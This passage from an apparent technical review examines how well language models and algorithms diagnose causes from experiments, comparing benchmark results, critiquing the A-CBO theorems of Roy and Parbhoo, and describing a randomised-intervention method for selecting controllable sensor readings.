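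The models also tended to treat noise as evidence. When the results expected under two faults differed by less than the measurement error, the correct answer was that the result was inconclusive. The models gave that answer only 30–53% of the time. In a gate, the same error could lead to an approval based on an inconclusive trial.

The agent reached the right diagnosis in 71% of sessions where it both raised and lowered the faulty gene, compared with 4% of sessions where it tried only one direction. This does not prove that testing both directions helps, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly.

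### Which results apply to current models

| Study | Main skill tested | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *CausalGame* | Noticing that data mislead | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* | Designing and reading experiments | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| *Causal Discovery Bench* | Designing experiments | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* | Reading results | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 |

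Most of the failures above come from older models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4.6 and the Opus 4 models with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. *Causal Discovery Bench* includes these newer models, but the increase in error from 0.11 to 0.32 is for Sonnet 4.6 alone.

Astra's perfect score shows that at least one newer model can design suitable experiments when nothing is hidden. No comparable result exists for reading complicated evidence or for noticing a hidden confounder during a series of experiments. A larger model also isn't necessarily better at design. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small and fast model, found exactly the right causes in 93% of cases, more often than any of the larger "pro" models in the same comparison.

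An agent can reach the correct answer without experimenting well. The two weakest models in that comparison settled only 2% and 5% of the candidate variables by experiment, yet they named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of cases. So an operator should check the record of the trial as well as its conclusion.

### Leaving the decision to an algorithm

An operator can instead have a conventional program make the causal decision, as CIVeX does with logs. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, preprint, May 2026) argues that language models need this kind of help and offers two theorems in support.

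The first theorem limits how differently a model can score two answers that look almost the same to it. If the similarity of the answers falls short of 1 by δ, the scores can differ by at most

B × κ × √(2δ)

where B limits the size of the model's weights and κ the size of its internal representation of an answer. With B and κ both equal to 1, the largest possible difference is 0.14 when δ is 0.01, and 0.014 when δ is 0.0001. Long descriptions of two causal graphs may differ by only a few words, so a model may be unable to tell the right one from the wrong one.

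The theorem assumes that B stays fixed and that training barely changes the model's internal features, a condition known as the lazy regime. It does not cover models that learn new features during training, so it does not show that language models in general must fail at this task.

In Roy and Parbhoo's alternative, A-CBO, the language model first lists candidate graphs, and a program gives them equal weight. The program then picks the yes/no question about an intervention that would best distinguish the candidates, such as whether imposing a restart would change recovery. The language model answers, the program updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and the process repeats.

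According to the second theorem, if there are n candidates and the model answers wrongly with probability η, the number of questions needed is

T = log n ÷ log((1 − η)/η), rounded up

and the program picks the true graph with probability at least 1 − nηᵀ. This requires that the true graph is among the candidates, that some intervention distinguishes it from each of the others, and that the model is right more than half the time.

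The stated probability cannot be correct in general. With ten candidate graphs and a model that is right 60% of the time, the formula gives six questions and a 96% chance of success. But six yes/no answers can form only 64 patterns. If the errors are independent, no pattern has a probability above 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, under any graph. A program choosing among ten equally likely graphs can therefore be right at most 64 × 4.7% ÷ 10 = 30% of the time. The argument holds only if all six answers are correct, but the proof accounts only for the chance that all six are wrong. Asking more questions would help if the errors were independent, but a language model that is wrong about a system is likely to repeat its mistake.

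The larger problem for a gate is that the "experiments" are questions to the language model, not interventions on the real system. Roy and Parbhoo justify this by assuming that the model's answers are mostly right. In the restart case, the model would have to supply the effect that we cannot identify from the logs.

Roy and Parbhoo's own example has the same difficulty. It compares a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. They state that observational data can distinguish the two, but both graphs imply the same pattern of correlations and independences. A model given only this pattern cannot determine what an intervention on V₁ would do.

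A-CBO did improve reasoning from given facts. On Corr2Cause, a test of which causal claims follow from a list of correlations, it raised the F1 score of the model GLM-5.1 from 34.2% to 93.2%. Results on a second test with larger graphs are harder to interpret. By Roy and Parbhoo's description, every correct answer is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

The same updating would be much more useful if it used results from real trials instead of the model's answers. A language model could propose the candidate graphs, and ordinary code could set the sample size, assign the action at random and calculate the verdict.

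### Randomising an agent's own actions

Interventional boundary discovery is a fixed algorithm that does run real interventions, although so far only in simulators. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, developed it in March for reinforcement-learning agents that control simulated robots. Such an agent may receive dozens of sensor readings that its actions cannot influence, and these can make it harder to learn a good policy. The algorithm finds the readings that the agent can influence:

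1. Run the robot 80 times with a preset pattern of actions and 80 times with random ones, for 200 steps each.
2. For every reading, calculate the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each run.
3. Test whether these changes differ between the two sets of runs, with a correction for the number of tests.
4. Keep the readings that differ and discard the rest.

In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target, an agent trained on 50 irrelevant readings as well as the 6 real ones scored 12. When the algorithm selected the readings, the agent scored 929, about the same as an agent given only the real ones (925). The algorithm's selection matched the results of using only the real readings in 11 of 12 settings.

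A further test added a hidden confounder that influenced both the robot's actions and 12 irrelevant readings. The F1 scores for picking the right readings were:

| Method | No hidden confounder | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional boundary discovery | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Predicting past actions from the readings | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Measuring the association between actions and readings | 0.92 | 0.40 |

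With the confounder present, the association-based method wrongly kept 8.5 of the 12 irrelevant readings on average. Interventional boundary discovery was unaffected because it chose the actions at random.

The algorithm assumes that the operator can safely override the agent's actions and that the system does not change during the test. It also needs 32,000 steps, which are easy to run in a simulator but probably unacceptable on a live service. It can detect whether a reading responds to the agent's actions, but not whether the response is good or bad.

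A small randomised trial could still help a developer choose what a gate should adjust for. If the trial shows that restarts change a logged measurement, the developer knows to leave that measurement out of a back-door adjustment.
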